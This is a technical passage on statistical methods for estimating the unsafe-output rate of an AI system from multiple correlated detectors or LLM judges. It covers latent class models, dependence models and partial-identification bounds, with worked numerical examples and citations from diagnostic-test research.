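Dependence between two detectors has a limit, because they can't share more false alarms than the one that raises fewer. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) gives this limit for both kinds of error. In the invented system, the limit for false alarms is reached when A also flags every safe output that B flags. The formula would then give an unsafe rate of 4.7% and a slightly negative false alarm rate for B, which is impossible. With shared misses, the unrounded estimate for A's sensitivity is 100.3%, which is also impossible. An auditor who sees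 such values can tell that something is wrong, but the 3.3% estimate comes with no impossible values.

### Harms that every detector misses

In the example of shared misses, C still catches some of what A and B miss. If no detector responds to a kind of harm, the model counts all of it as safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that language-model judges are generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, so a whole panel of them could miss the same harm.

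Suppose that 1% of the invented system's outputs are harmful financial advice, in addition to the 2% that are unsafe in other ways, and that all three detectors flag this advice exactly as often as they flag safe outputs. The true unsafe rate is then 3%, but the flag patterns are the same as before, so the formula still gives 2%. It also gives A a sensitivity of 90%, although A catches only 61% of unsafe outputs. Human review of a random sample could reveal the missing 1%, about 10 in every 1,000 outputs, if the reviewers recognise the advice as harmful.

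A survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates shows how large this error can be. The survey asked about bad grades in three different ways, and university records showed who had received a D or an F. The latent class model estimated that the three questions missed 2%, 45% and 1% of these graduates, but according to the records they missed 26%, 59% and 25%. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) takes these figures from a study by Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau.

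The flag-rate equation puts the prevalence, the share of graduates with a D or an F, at 45% with the model's error rates and 60% with the true ones. Many graduates apparently forgot or concealed their bad grades whichever way they were asked, and the model counted them as people who had never received any.

### Which way the bias goes

Shared errors usually make the detectors that share them look better than they are. Spencer gives a short proof of this, which he credits to Uebersax (1988). The proof assumes that each detector flags the fitted "unsafe" class at least as often as the fitted "safe" class, and that within each fitted class, the flags carry no further information about whether an output is truly unsafe.

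Some truly safe outputs are in the fitted safe class, where the detector flags them at its estimated false alarm rate. The others are in the fitted unsafe class, where it flags them at its estimated sensitivity, which is at least as high. The true false alarm rate is a weighted average of these two rates, so it can't be lower than the estimate. By the same argument, the true miss rate can't be lower than its estimate either.

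In the example with shared false alarms, A and B meet both conditions, and their estimated error rates are no higher than the true ones. C fails the second condition because its flags still carry information about the truth within the fitted unsafe class, where it flags 70% of the truly unsafe outputs and 1% of the others. The proof therefore doesn't cover C, whose estimated miss rate is too high.

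Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, found the same pattern in simulations with three or four tests, some of which shared errors. The model usually underestimated the error rates of the dependent tests and overestimated those of the independent ones. When the true prevalence was below 50%, the estimate was most often too high. Torrance considers the method most dangerous when prevalence is low and the false positive rate is high, which is the case in many safety audits.

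The direction of the error also depends on what else the auditor knows. Torrance cites a 1985 analysis by Vacek showing that, for two tests in two populations, shared errors can bias the prevalence estimate either way. The two-detector formula for audits with known-safe outputs behaves similarly. If A and B both flag 1% of safe outputs, it gives an unsafe rate of 1.2%, while the three-detector formula gives 3.3% for the same traffic. The known-safe outputs fix the false alarm rates, so the extra agreement raises the formula's estimates of the detectors' sensitivity and lowers its estimate of the unsafe rate. Here it gives A an impossible sensitivity of 149%, so the auditor would at least know that something was wrong.

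The bias isn't always serious. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated hidden factors that affect two tests at once and found that ignoring them generally caused little bias, even when their effects were moderate. The bias is also small in the invented system. Suppose half of the safe outputs are slightly harder to classify, so that A flags 4% of them and B flags 3%, while A flags 2% of the other half and B flags 1%. The three-detector estimate would be 2.01%.

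A small group of very misleading outputs causes much more error. If A and B each flagged 70% of the same 2% of safe outputs, and the rest of their false alarms were independent, they would both flag about 1% of all safe outputs, which is enough to produce the 3.3% estimate. Auditors should therefore look for narrow kinds of harmless text that set off several detectors, such as crime fiction or questions about medicine doses.

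### Why fit checks can blame the wrong detectors

With four or more detectors, an auditor can check whether each pair agrees as often as the fitted model predicts. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tried this check on 504,000 simulated datasets with four tests, in which only tests 1 and 2 tended to miss the same cases. Ignoring this dependence raised the estimated sensitivities of the two tests by about 9 percentage points in the median dataset and tended to lower the estimated prevalence. The 95% intervals for the two sensitivities contained the true values only about 18% of the time overall, and about 5% in the largest datasets.

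The most sensitive check found some misfit in 74% of datasets. But it flagged tests 1 and 2, the dependent pair, in only 12% of datasets, and tests 3 and 4, which were independent, in 65%. Okkaoglu and colleagues explain this with a case in which all four tests were equally accurate. Tests 1 and 2 agreed on 87% of people because of their shared misses, and every other pair agreed on 82%. The model fitted the high agreement by estimating that tests 1 and 2 were more accurate than tests 3 and 4. It then predicted that tests 3 and 4 would agree on only 79% of people, below the actual 82%, so the check flagged that pair.

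The check worked properly in some settings where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than the dependent pair, but an auditor without labels can't know whether that is so. Okkaoglu and colleagues say that analysts should ideally use knowledge of how the tests work to decide which ones may share errors before fitting the model. For AI detectors, that means listing those that share a base model, training data or instructions. The list will be incomplete, because judges from different companies are also highly correlated.

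## Models that allow detectors' errors to be correlated

An auditor with a set of outputs known to be safe can count how often detectors raise false alarms on the same output. Shared misses are harder to observe because unsafe outputs are rare, and most attempts to deal with them rely on a statistical model of how errors coincide. Every such model adds unknowns to the latent class model, and estimating them requires outputs of known status, prior assumptions or additional detectors.

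### What known-safe outputs show directly

In the invented system where A and B both flag 1% of safe outputs, an auditor with known-safe outputs can apply the two-detector formula to each pair. The formula gives 1.2% for A and B, but the true rate of 2.0% for A and C and for B and C. The low estimate suggests that A and B share errors, but it doesn't show whether they share false alarms or misses. If they shared misses instead, as in the earlier example, the formula would give 1.8% for A and B and again 2.0% for the other two pairs.

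The known-safe outputs that both detectors flag show which it is. A and B both flag about 100 in every 10,000, where independence predicts 6. The auditor can put this measured rate into the model. Let d₀ be the joint false alarm rate minus f_A f_B, or 0.0094 as before. In the notation of the two-detector formula, where m is a detector's excess flag rate and c_AB is the covariance of the flags,

c_AB + m_A m_B = m_A m_B / θ + (1 − θ) d₀

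The left side is 0.02278 and m_A m_B is 0.000271, so the only positive solution is θ = 2%, the true rate. Setting d₀ to zero gives the original formula and its estimate of 1.2%. With a million outputs from traffic and 10,000 known-safe outputs, a large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval of about 1.6% to 2.4%. Two detectors are therefore enough to estimate the rate even when their false alarms are correlated, provided their misses are independent.

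Much weaker dependence can matter when unsafe outputs are rarer. Suppose A and B flagged the same 12 in every 10,000 safe outputs, instead of the same 6. This would raise the three-detector estimate by less than 0.1 percentage points if 2% of outputs were unsafe, but would almost triple it if only 47 in 100,000 were. With 10,000 known-safe outputs, the auditor could barely tell 12 from 6, and would need closer to 100,000. Those outputs must also include the kinds of text that cause the shared false alarms, such as crime fiction.

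The auditor needs labelled unsafe outputs to measure shared misses. In the earlier example, A and B both miss 10 of every 100 unsafe outputs instead of 2, so 100 labelled ones would probably reveal the problem. Reviewers can't find joint misses if they look only at outputs that A or B flagged. A random sample would need about 5,000 outputs to include 100 unsafe ones. Reviewing about 170 outputs flagged by C would also yield 100, since 59% of C's flags are correct. But that sample gives the right joint miss rate only if C's errors are independent of A's and B's.

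### Covariances between pairs of detectors

The most direct model adds a covariance for each pair of detectors, as Dendukuri and Joseph do. The probability that A and B both flag an unsafe output becomes

P(A and B flag | unsafe) = s_A s_B + d₁

and the probability that both flag a safe one becomes f_A f_B + d₀. The model adds the same amount to the probability that neither flags the output, and subtracts it from each of the two patterns in which only one does. Each detector's own error rates therefore stay the same.

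Each pair of detectors whose errors may be correlated adds two unknowns, one covariance for safe outputs and one for unsafe outputs. With three detectors, the model that assumes independent errors already has as many unknowns as equations, so adding even one covariance makes the model impossible to identify from unlabelled traffic alone. Dendukuri and Joseph use prior distributions to supply the missing information.

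Known-safe outputs help a great deal. With three detectors, they determine the three false alarm rates and every dependence among false alarms. The remaining unknowns are θ, three sensitivities and three values of d₁. If there is no further dependence among all three detectors at once, that makes seven unknowns, the same as the number of pattern frequencies, but the equations can still have two solutions. The two solutions for the original invented system, where all errors are independent, are as follows.

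| | First solution (true) | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate | 2% | 4% |
| Sensitivity of A | 90% | 46.5% |
| Sensitivity of B | 80% | 41% |
| Sensitivity of C | 70% | 35.5% |
| Correlation between A's and B's misses | 0 | 0.7 |

In the second solution, half of the unsafe outputs are of a kind that every detector flags as rarely as it flags safe outputs. The other half are the unsafe outputs of the first solution. Both solutions predict the same frequency for every flag pattern and have a positive J for every detector. An auditor with good evidence that A catches more than half of all unsafe outputs can rule out the second solution.

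With more than three detectors, the auditor can add correlation terms and test whether they improve the fit, as *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* recommends. That study of genetic tests found no convincing evidence of correlated errors and argues that independence is sometimes a reasonable assumption. However, Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) write in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* that adding dependence directly to the traditional latent class model is very difficult with three or more tests and generally does not work well.

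### A shared level of difficulty

Qu, Tan and Kutner proposed a more economical model in 1996. It assumes that some members of a class are harder to classify than others, and that this difficulty affects all the tests. Each output has an unobserved value γ, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and detector j flags an unsafe output with probability

Φ(a_j + b_j γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Statisticians call γ a random effect. The constant b_j measures how strongly it affects detector j, and if every b_j is zero, the errors are independent. Safe outputs have their own values of a_j and b_j. Averaged over all unsafe outputs, the detector's sensitivity is

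s_j = Φ( a_j / √(1 + b_j²) )

Suppose b is 1 for both A and B in the unsafe class, and their sensitivities are still 0.90 and 0.80. A then catches 99.8% of unsafe outputs that are one standard deviation easier than average, 79% of those one standard deviation harder, and 43% of those two standard deviations harder. B also does worse on the harder outputs, so the share of unsafe outputs that both detectors miss is about 5%, rather than the 2% it would be if their errors were independent.

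The model adds one unknown per detector in each class. An analyst can reduce the number added to two by giving all detectors the same b within a class, but this requires every detector to respond to difficulty equally.

The model's main weakness is that it uses a single γ to account for all the dependence. Suppose detectors A and B share one base model and D and E share another. If b is positive for all four, the model also makes A's errors correlate with D's, even if those errors are actually unrelated. Cerullo and colleagues compare this model with the latent class multivariate probit model, which gives every pair its own correlation in each class. They simulated five tests on 300 or 3,000 people with a disease prevalence of 20%.

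The multivariate probit model performed best overall. The random-effect model did acceptably on data with the structure it assumes, but failed when some pairs of detectors had strongly correlated errors and others had barely correlated ones. In those cases it was sometimes worse than the independence model, which itself did badly on most of the dependent data. When the errors were independent, the multivariate probit model was nearly as accurate as the independence model. With 300 people, its combined error in sensitivity and specificity was 8.7 percentage points under the best priors, against 8.8 for the independence model. With 3,000 people, the figures were 3.7 and 2.9.

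Conditions in these simulations were more favourable than in most safety audits. One person in five had the disease, and the models used informative priors for the first test, centred close to its true accuracy. Cerullo and colleagues also found that getting the correlations wrong did less harm when sensitivities were high, because nearly everyone with the disease then tests positive.

### Subclasses of safe and unsafe outputs

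The largest errors in the invented system come from one small group of very misleading texts, which a smooth range of difficulty describes poorly. *Nested Partially-Latent Class Models for Dependent Binary Data; Estimating Disease Etiology* handles such groups by dividing each class into unobserved subclasses. The tests are independent within a subclass, but their positive rates can differ between subclasses, which makes the tests dependent across the whole class.

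The earlier example with detectors A and B has this structure. One subclass is the misleading 2% of safe outputs, of which each detector flags 70%. The other is the remaining 98%, ordinary text, of which A flags 1.6% and B flags 0.6%.

In the pneumonia study, let ν_g be the share of controls in subclass g, and let f_kg be the false alarm rate of test k in that subclass. The probability of a control's results is

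P(x | control) = Σ_g ν_g ∏ₖ f_kg^(x_k) (1 − f_kg)^(1 − x_k)

For a case caused by pathogen j, test j has a sensitivity s_jg in each subclass, and the other tests keep the controls' false alarm rates:

P(x | cause j) = Σ_g η_g s_jg^(x_j) (1 − s_jg)^(1 − x_j) × ∏_(k≠j) f_kg^(x_k) (1 − f_kg)^(1 − x_k)

As in the original model, the probability for a case is the average of these terms over the possible causes, weighted by each cause's share. Cases have their own subclass weights, η_g, because a lung infection may change how often microbes appear together in a swab. With one subclass, the formulas reduce to the original partially-latent class model. With K tests, each additional subclass adds 2K + 2 unknowns: a false alarm rate and a sensitivity for each test, and one weight each for controls and cases.

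The analyst doesn't have to choose the number of subclasses in advance. The model uses a stick-breaking prior, which gives the first subclass a random fraction of the total weight of 1, the second a random fraction of what remains, and so on. The fractions come from a Beta(1, α) distribution. If α is 1, the first three weights average 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The model also estimates α from the data, so it can use more subclasses when the tests are strongly dependent and very few when they are not. The model's Gibbs sampler works like the original one, with an extra step that draws a subclass for every child.

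Controls now also show how the false alarms coincide, but the nested model still needs the experts' ranges for the sensitivities.

*Supplementary Materials to Nested Partially-Latent Class Models for Dependent Binary Data* (Wu, Deloria-Knoll and Zeger, 2016) compares the two models on 1,000 simulated datasets per setting, each with five pathogens, 500 cases and 500 controls. When dependence was weak, neither model's average error exceeded 1.9 percentage points for any pathogen. When dependence was strong, the result depended on how the cases and controls were divided between the two true subclasses.

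| Strong dependence, pathogen C (true share 15%) | Original model | Nested model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all cases in one subclass | +26.2 points | +4.5 points |
| 95% intervals containing the true share | 0% | 89% |
| Average error, cases divided like controls | +3.7 points | +2.1 points |
| 95% intervals containing the true share | 91% | 97% |

The nested model was sometimes less accurate than the original model. In one setting where a quarter of the cases were in the first subclass, its average error for the most common pathogen was 5.7 points, compared with 0.2 for the original. With strong dependence, some of the nested model's nominal 95% intervals contained the true share only about 80% of the time.

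On real PERCH data from one site, with 592 cases, 613 controls and six pathogens, the nested model reproduced the observed associations between pathogens better than the original model did. The original model's predictions differed significantly from the data for nine pairs of pathogens and the nested model's predictions for three, where we would expect one or two by chance. The estimated share of cases caused by rhinovirus was 5.2% (95% interval 0.3% to 17.9%) under the original model and 15.1% (5.9% to 27.5%) under the nested model. RSV was the most common named cause under both. Nobody knows the true shares for these children, so the better fit doesn't establish that 15.1% is the more accurate estimate.

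An audit could use subclasses in the same way, but it would need known-safe outputs. From unlabelled flags alone, the auditor can't tell whether a group that sets off A and B but not C consists of misleading safe outputs or unsafe outputs that C misses. If, say, crime fiction is more common in the traffic than among the known-safe outputs, it would help to let the subclass weights differ between the two. Joint false alarm counts alone would then not be enough, because the auditor would have to identify the subclasses themselves. With three detectors, this works only if each detector's false alarm rate differs between the two subclasses. In the example, C flags 1% of both, so the data don't separate the subclasses.

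In an ordinary Bayesian fit, a million unlabelled outputs can pull the estimated false alarm rates away from those measured on 10,000 known-safe outputs, especially if the rest of the model is wrong. Wu and colleagues describe a way to "cut" this feedback. The sampler updates the false alarm rates from the controls (here, the known-safe outputs) alone, then uses them for the cases (the unlabelled outputs). This only approximates a full Bayesian analysis, but it protects the false alarm rates from errors elsewhere in the model.

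### Interactions among judges

Ising models, which physicists developed to describe magnets, represent dependence as a tendency of pairs to agree or disagree. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, apply them to panels of language-model judges. With x_j equal to 1 if judge j flags the output, the probability of a pattern of votes within class y is proportional to

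exp( Σ_j h_j x_j + Σ_(j<k) W_jk x_j x_k )

The number h_j sets how readily judge j flags outputs in that class. A positive W_jk makes judges j and k more likely to flag the same outputs, and a negative one makes them less likely to. If every W_jk is zero, the judges are independent.

In the simpler version, the interactions W_jk are the same for safe and unsafe outputs. They cancel when comparing the two classes, so the best rule for classifying an output is still a weighted vote, with the weights and threshold adjusted for the dependence. In the fuller version, each class has its own interactions, and the rule also depends on which pairs of judges agree. This matters in the invented system with shared false alarms, where an output that A and B flag but C does not has a 31% probability of being unsafe, compared with 88% if the errors were independent.

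Assuming that judges' errors are independent can produce a wrong probability even when every judge's error rates are known. Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three judges and two equally common classes. One pattern of votes implies a 4% probability of the positive class, but the independence rule gives 97% using the correct error rates.

They also tested the models on real data with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models. The table gives the tested models' accuracy on test items after they learned from the judges' unlabelled votes.

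| Task | Separate interactions | Shared interactions | Independent, weighted vote | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 90% | 88% | 82% | 80% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 79% | 77% | 72% | 69% |
| Is a summary correct? | 68% | 64% | 61% | 60% |

These are clear improvements in classifying individual items, but the experiments don't show how well the models estimate prevalence or error rates. The toxicity data contained equal numbers of comments from four levels of toxicity, so toxic comments were far more common than unsafe outputs are in most traffic. The paper's theoretical results compare the best possible rules when the true model is known, and Balasubramanian and colleagues leave open whether the fitting algorithms reliably find those rules.

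Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that if the shared difficulty has only a weak effect, the random-effect model is approximately an Ising model with shared interactions of a restricted form.

The next table counts the unknowns when the auditor has only unlabelled traffic.

| Model | 3 detectors (7 frequencies) | 4 detectors (15) | 5 detectors (31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 7 | 9 | 11 |
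| Random effect, one b per class | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Random effect, separate b for each detector | 13 | 17 | 21 |
| Two subclasses in each class | 15 | 19 | 23 |
| Ising, shared interactions | 10 | 15 | 21 |
| Ising with separate interactions, or a covariance for every pair | 13 | 21 | 31 |

None of the dependence models can be identified with three detectors. With five, they all have at least as many frequencies as unknowns, which is necessary for identification but not sufficient. The subclass model, for example, also needs a way to decide which subclasses are unsafe.

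### Repeated verdicts from one judge

An auditor with only one judge might run it several times on each output and treat the runs as separate detectors. Zhang and Martinez tested this on answers to reasoning questions, so their results concern accuracy, not safety. They used 52,500 judgments, with ten runs per item, from 42 combinations of seven open models (1 to 32 billion parameters), three prompts and two sets of questions.

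Let θ be the share of correct answers, s the probability that the judge accepts a correct one, and f the false acceptance rate, the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the runs were independent given the truth, the number k of N runs that accept an item would follow a mixture of two binomial distributions:

k ~ (1 − θ) Bin(N, f) + θ Bin(N, s)

Zhang and Martinez replace each binomial with a beta-binomial. Every item then has its own acceptance probability, drawn from a beta distribution with mean f for wrong answers and s for correct ones. This adds one unknown, ρ, the correlation between two runs on the same item.

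On the question set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, the correlation measured with human labels was between 0.50 and 0.93. By the formula for the effective number of detectors, ten runs were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent runs, and even an unlimited number would have been equivalent to less than two.

On these data, the binomial model's 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate missed the value from human labels in all 42 settings. The model also underestimated the judge's total error rate, f + (1 − s), in every setting, by a median of 31 percentage points. A judge that repeats the same verdict produces counts near 0 or 10, and the binomial model treats this consistency as accuracy, even on items where the judge is wrong every time.

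On the balanced set, the beta-binomial model's intervals contained the true prevalence in 19 of 21 settings and the true false acceptance rate also in 19. On the harder set, they contained the true prevalence in 19 of 21 settings but the true false acceptance rate in only 12. In seven of the nine settings where they missed that rate, J was zero or negative, which the unlabelled model assumes cannot happen.

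Most of the improvement came from wider intervals. On the balanced set, the average interval for the false acceptance rate was 53 percentage points wide, compared with 4 for the binomial model. The prevalence estimates were accurate only when the judge was good, with an average error of 2.7 percentage points when J was above 0.8 and 33.5 when it was below 0.2. Even an error of 2.7 points would be larger than the whole unsafe rate in the invented system.

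Estimating ρ also requires more runs. If it is known, three are enough to identify the other parameters. If it isn't, five are enough for almost all parameter values, but four are not. Zhang and Martinez give an example in which two very different judges produce the same distribution of counts from four runs:

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers | 50% | 25% |
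| False acceptance rate | 15% | 38% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 5% |
| Correlation between runs | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A fifth run distinguishes them in principle, but the estimates can still be poor when the correlation is high. In simulations with 250 items, ten runs and a true total error rate of 25%, the beta-binomial model underestimated that rate by 1.6 percentage points when the correlation was 0.50. The underestimate grew to 10 points at a correlation of 0.75 and 18.7 points at 0.90, close to the binomial model's 21.7. At a correlation of 1, every run gives the same results as the first, so further runs add no information.

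Zhang and Martinez also tried labelling fewer than the 10% of items described earlier. Where J was about 0.16, labelling 5% of the items (five to seven) reduced the average error in estimated prevalence from 28.6 to 3.0 percentage points. This result is too favourable because these labels, too, matched the true mix of correct and wrong answers. In a random sample of seven items from a half-correct set, the share of correct answers would have a standard error of about 19 percentage points. With 5% labelled, 6 of the 15 fits at this level of J ranked the items in reverse order.

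### When different models fit equally well

Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, show that even if a model allows for dependence between tests, its estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can be biased if it gives that dependence the wrong form. With few tests, comparing likelihoods or other checks of fit may not show which form is right.

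Erosheva and Joutard write in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard* that several recent approaches build on either the random-effect model of Qu, Tan and Kutner or the finite mixture model that Albert and Dodd used. The finite mixture model assumes that every test correctly classifies the clearest members of each class and that the tests err independently on the rest. Both assumptions are plausible for AI outputs, some of which are blatantly unsafe.

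*Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reviews earlier studies of this choice, which found that the two models give substantially different estimates and are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. Cerullo and colleagues point out that a coding error in the study's own simulations of the random-effect model let the shared difficulty vary between tests, but this doesn't affect the earlier findings.

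Adding detectors may not settle the choice. In the invented system, the solutions of 2% and 4% would still fit equally well if the auditor added any number of known-safe outputs, or ten more detectors that also can't recognise the extra unsafe outputs. An auditor can fit several dependence models and report how much the estimates differ, but the true rate may lie outside the range of those estimates, which covers only the models the auditor tried.

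Labels of known accuracy are a better remedy. Albert and Dodd's *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008) adds a gold standard for some of the cases. According to *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, a short summary by the US National Institutes of Health, having a gold standard for even a small percentage of cases made the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

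That percentage can be smaller when unsafe outputs are more common. If careful reviewers labelled 1,000 random outputs from the invented system, they would find about 20 unsafe ones if the true rate is 2% and about 40 if it is 4%, a difference that chance would rarely produce. If the possible rates were 47 and 94 in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 would usually contain at most one unsafe output, and the auditor would need more than 40,000 labels to tell the rates apart as reliably. With fewer labels, the estimate would still depend mainly on the chosen dependence model, and the auditor might prefer to report bounds that don't require one.

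## Bounds on the unsafe rate when the dependence is unknown

An auditor can report a range for the unsafe rate without assuming how the detectors' errors are related. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer derive such ranges for panels of language models whose errors may depend on each other in any way. Calculating the ranges requires minimum values for the detectors' accuracy, because the flags alone are consistent with any unsafe rate.

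### Why flags alone fit every unsafe rate

Let p(u) be the share of outputs with flag pattern u, and let q₁(u) and q₀(u) be the probabilities of that pattern among unsafe and safe outputs. Then

p(u) = θ q₁(u) + (1 − θ) q₀(u)

If q₁ and q₀ both equal p, the right side equals p(u) for every θ, so every unsafe rate from 0 to 1 fits the data perfectly.

In the invented system, this would mean that A flags 4.74% of unsafe outputs and the same share of safe ones, and that A and B overlap because both react to something unrelated to harm. Assuming conditional independence ruled this out, because detectors with a J of zero and independent errors would overlap only by chance.

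Assuming that unsafe outputs attract at least as many flags as safe ones doesn't narrow the bounds, because the assumption holds even when both attract equal numbers. Requiring every J to be above zero barely helps, because J can be arbitrarily close to zero and every rate strictly between 0 and 1 still fits.

Confidence intervals have the same problem. Suppose a method's intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time under any dependence. If the flags were unrelated to harm, the data would look the same at every unsafe rate, so the intervals would have to include each rate with a probability of at least 95%. The data can't distinguish this case from one where the flags are informative, so the intervals must be equally wide in both. Chen and colleagues prove that a method that always reports a single interval must report the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

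Disagreement between detectors gives some information about their accuracy. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, points out that two detectors that disagree can't both be perfect, while complete agreement rules out no level of accuracy. In one example, GPT-4 and a group of human graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the first, the second or a tie. The totals for each verdict were enough to show that at least one grader was right no more than about 46% of the time on at least one kind of verdict. This kind of check can show that a detector is weak, but it doesn't determine how many outputs are unsafe.

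### Bounds from minimum accuracy

Suppose labelled outputs show that a detector's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b. The unsafe rate is lowest if the detector catches every unsafe output and raises as many false alarms as the floor on specificity allows. The flag-rate equation is then μ = θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b). The unsafe rate is highest if there are no false alarms and the sensitivity is only a, so that μ = θa. Solving both equations gives

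(μ + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ μ/a

with any value below 0 or above 1 replaced by that limit. For one detector with these two floors, no narrower range is justified.

The floors in the next table are slightly below the true accuracy of the invented detectors.

| Detector | Flag rate | Sensitivity at least | Specificity at least | Range for the unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.74% | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.8% to 5.6% |
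| B | 3.56% | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.6% to 4.7% |
| C | 2.38% | 0.60 | 0.985 | 0.9% to 4.0% |

The true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between about 0.9% and 4.0%. This holds no matter how strongly the detectors' errors depend on each other, because each range uses only one detector's flag rate.

The auditor should set each floor at a lower confidence limit rather than at the measured accuracy. If C flags 1% of known-safe outputs, the auditor needs about 1,700 of them to show with 95% confidence that its specificity is at least 0.985. If A catches 90% of labelled unsafe outputs, the auditor needs about 160 of them to show with the same confidence that its sensitivity is at least 0.85. The auditor needs more outputs if all six floors must hold together with 95% confidence.

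Imperfect reviewers lower the floors further. Obradović gives an example in which a reference test has 90% sensitivity and specificity, half its results are positive, and a new test agrees with 90% of its positive results and 90% of its negative results. If the two tests' errors can depend on each other in any way, the new test's sensitivity could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Obradović then assumes that when the reference test is wrong, the new test is more likely than not to make the same mistake. This narrows the range to 80–90% but doesn't raise the lower limit, so it wouldn't give an auditor a better floor.

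The flags can also show that a set of floors is wrong. Suppose vendors promised a specificity of at least 0.99 for B and a sensitivity of at least 0.95 for C. B's flags would then imply an unsafe rate of at least 2.6%, and C's flags a rate of at most 2.5%, so at least one promise must be false. But wrong floors can still leave a range that looks reasonable.

### What the full flag pattern adds

The ranges above don't account for how often the detectors flag the same output. If A catches at least 85% of unsafe outputs and C at least 60%, they miss at most 15% and 40%, so at least 45% must be caught by both. Of every 100,000 outputs, 1,289 are flagged by both A and C, so at most 1,289/0.45 = 2,864 can be unsafe, or 2.9%.

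Using all three detectors lowers the limit further. Their floors add up to 2.2, so unsafe outputs must receive at least 2.2 flags on average. The largest group of outputs with that average contains all 1,009 outputs with three flags, all 902 with two, and 522 of those with only one. That makes 2,433 outputs, so the unsafe rate is at most 2.4%.

A linear programme, which finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity under linear constraints, does this calculation for any panel. Let h(u) be the share of traffic that has flag pattern u and is unsafe. The computer minimises and then maximises θ = Σ h(u), subject to three kinds of constraint:

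- for every pattern, 0 ≤ h(u) ≤ p(u);
- for every detector j, the sum of h(u) over the patterns in which j flags the output is at least a_j θ;
- for every detector j, the sum of p(u) − h(u) over the same patterns is at most (1 − b_j)(1 − θ).

For the invented system, the resulting bounds on the unsafe rate are 0.9% and 2.4%. The lower bound doesn't improve, because every floor would still be met if the only unsafe outputs were 893 of the 1,009 that all three detectors flag.

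Auditors sometimes store only the number of detectors that flagged each output. The next table shows how much this widens the bounds for the original invented system and for the version in which A and B both flag 1% of safe outputs.

| Information used | Independent errors | A and B share false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of flags | 0.7% to 4.9% | 0.7% to 4.9% |
| How many outputs have 0, 1, 2 or 3 flags | 0.7% to 2.4% | 0.7% to 3.2% |
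| Each detector's flag rate | 0.9% to 4.0% | 0.9% to 4.0% |
| Full flag pattern | 0.9% to 2.4% | 0.9% to 2.9% |

A vote count treats an output that A and B flag the same as one that A and C flag. In the last column, many of the outputs with two flags are false alarms by A and B. C flags few of these outputs, so the full pattern limits how many can be unsafe. The three-detector formula gave 3.3% for this traffic, above the upper limit of 2.9%. It also put C's sensitivity at 42%, well below the floor of 60%.

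When one judge is asked several times, there are no separate detectors to tell apart, so the number of positive answers can be enough. Chen and colleagues simulate a judge that answers the same question five times about each item, where the true share of positives is 65%. With both floors at 0.70, the average number of positive answers bounds that share between 38.3% and 81.2%. Using the full distribution of counts narrows the range to 47.9–78.4%.

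If only 47 in 100,000 of the invented system's outputs were unsafe, the same floors would give a lower limit of zero. C would flag 1.03% of the traffic, and its specificity floor allows a false alarm rate of 1.5%, so every flag could be false. The upper limit would be 1.7% using the detectors' separate flag rates and 0.12% using the full pattern of flags.

### Bounds from unanimous flags and other patterns

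The auditor can also measure what share of the outputs with a particular pattern is unsafe. If that share is at least ρ, then θ is at least ρ times the pattern's frequency. For example, 1.009% of outputs are flagged by all three invented detectors. If labels show that at least 90% of these are unsafe, the unsafe rate is at least 0.9%.

An upper limit comes from a pattern that suggests an output is safe. If at least a share λ of the outputs with a pattern B is safe, then

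θ ≤ 1 − λ P(B)

Taking B as "at most one flag" gives a tighter limit here than "no flags", which allows all of the 7.8% of outputs with at least one flag to be unsafe. Outputs with at most one flag make up 98.09% of the total, and if at least 99.5% of them are safe, the unsafe rate is at most 2.4%. Finding four unsafe outputs in a random sample of 2,000 of them would support this value of λ with 95% confidence.

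These values of ρ and λ depend on the unsafe rate, as a detector's precision does, so the labels should come from the audited traffic. The auditor can instead use error rates within a class. If at most a share α of unsafe outputs has pattern B, then θ ≤ (1 − P(B))/(1 − α). With α at 15% and B defined as "at most one flag", the upper limit on θ is 2.2%.

An auditor who tries many patterns and keeps the one with the narrowest range may get a range that is narrow only by chance. Chen and colleagues recommend fixing the list of patterns before examining the unlabelled traffic and using confidence limits that hold for the whole list at once.

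### A test on toxic responses

Chen and colleagues tried the bounds on 1,000 responses that experts and three language models had labelled as toxic or not. The true share of toxic responses was 65.0%.

| Model | Flag rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Range from this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 79.5% | 87.1% | 49.7% to 70.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.3% | 66.2% | 84.9% | 39.1% to 73.0% |
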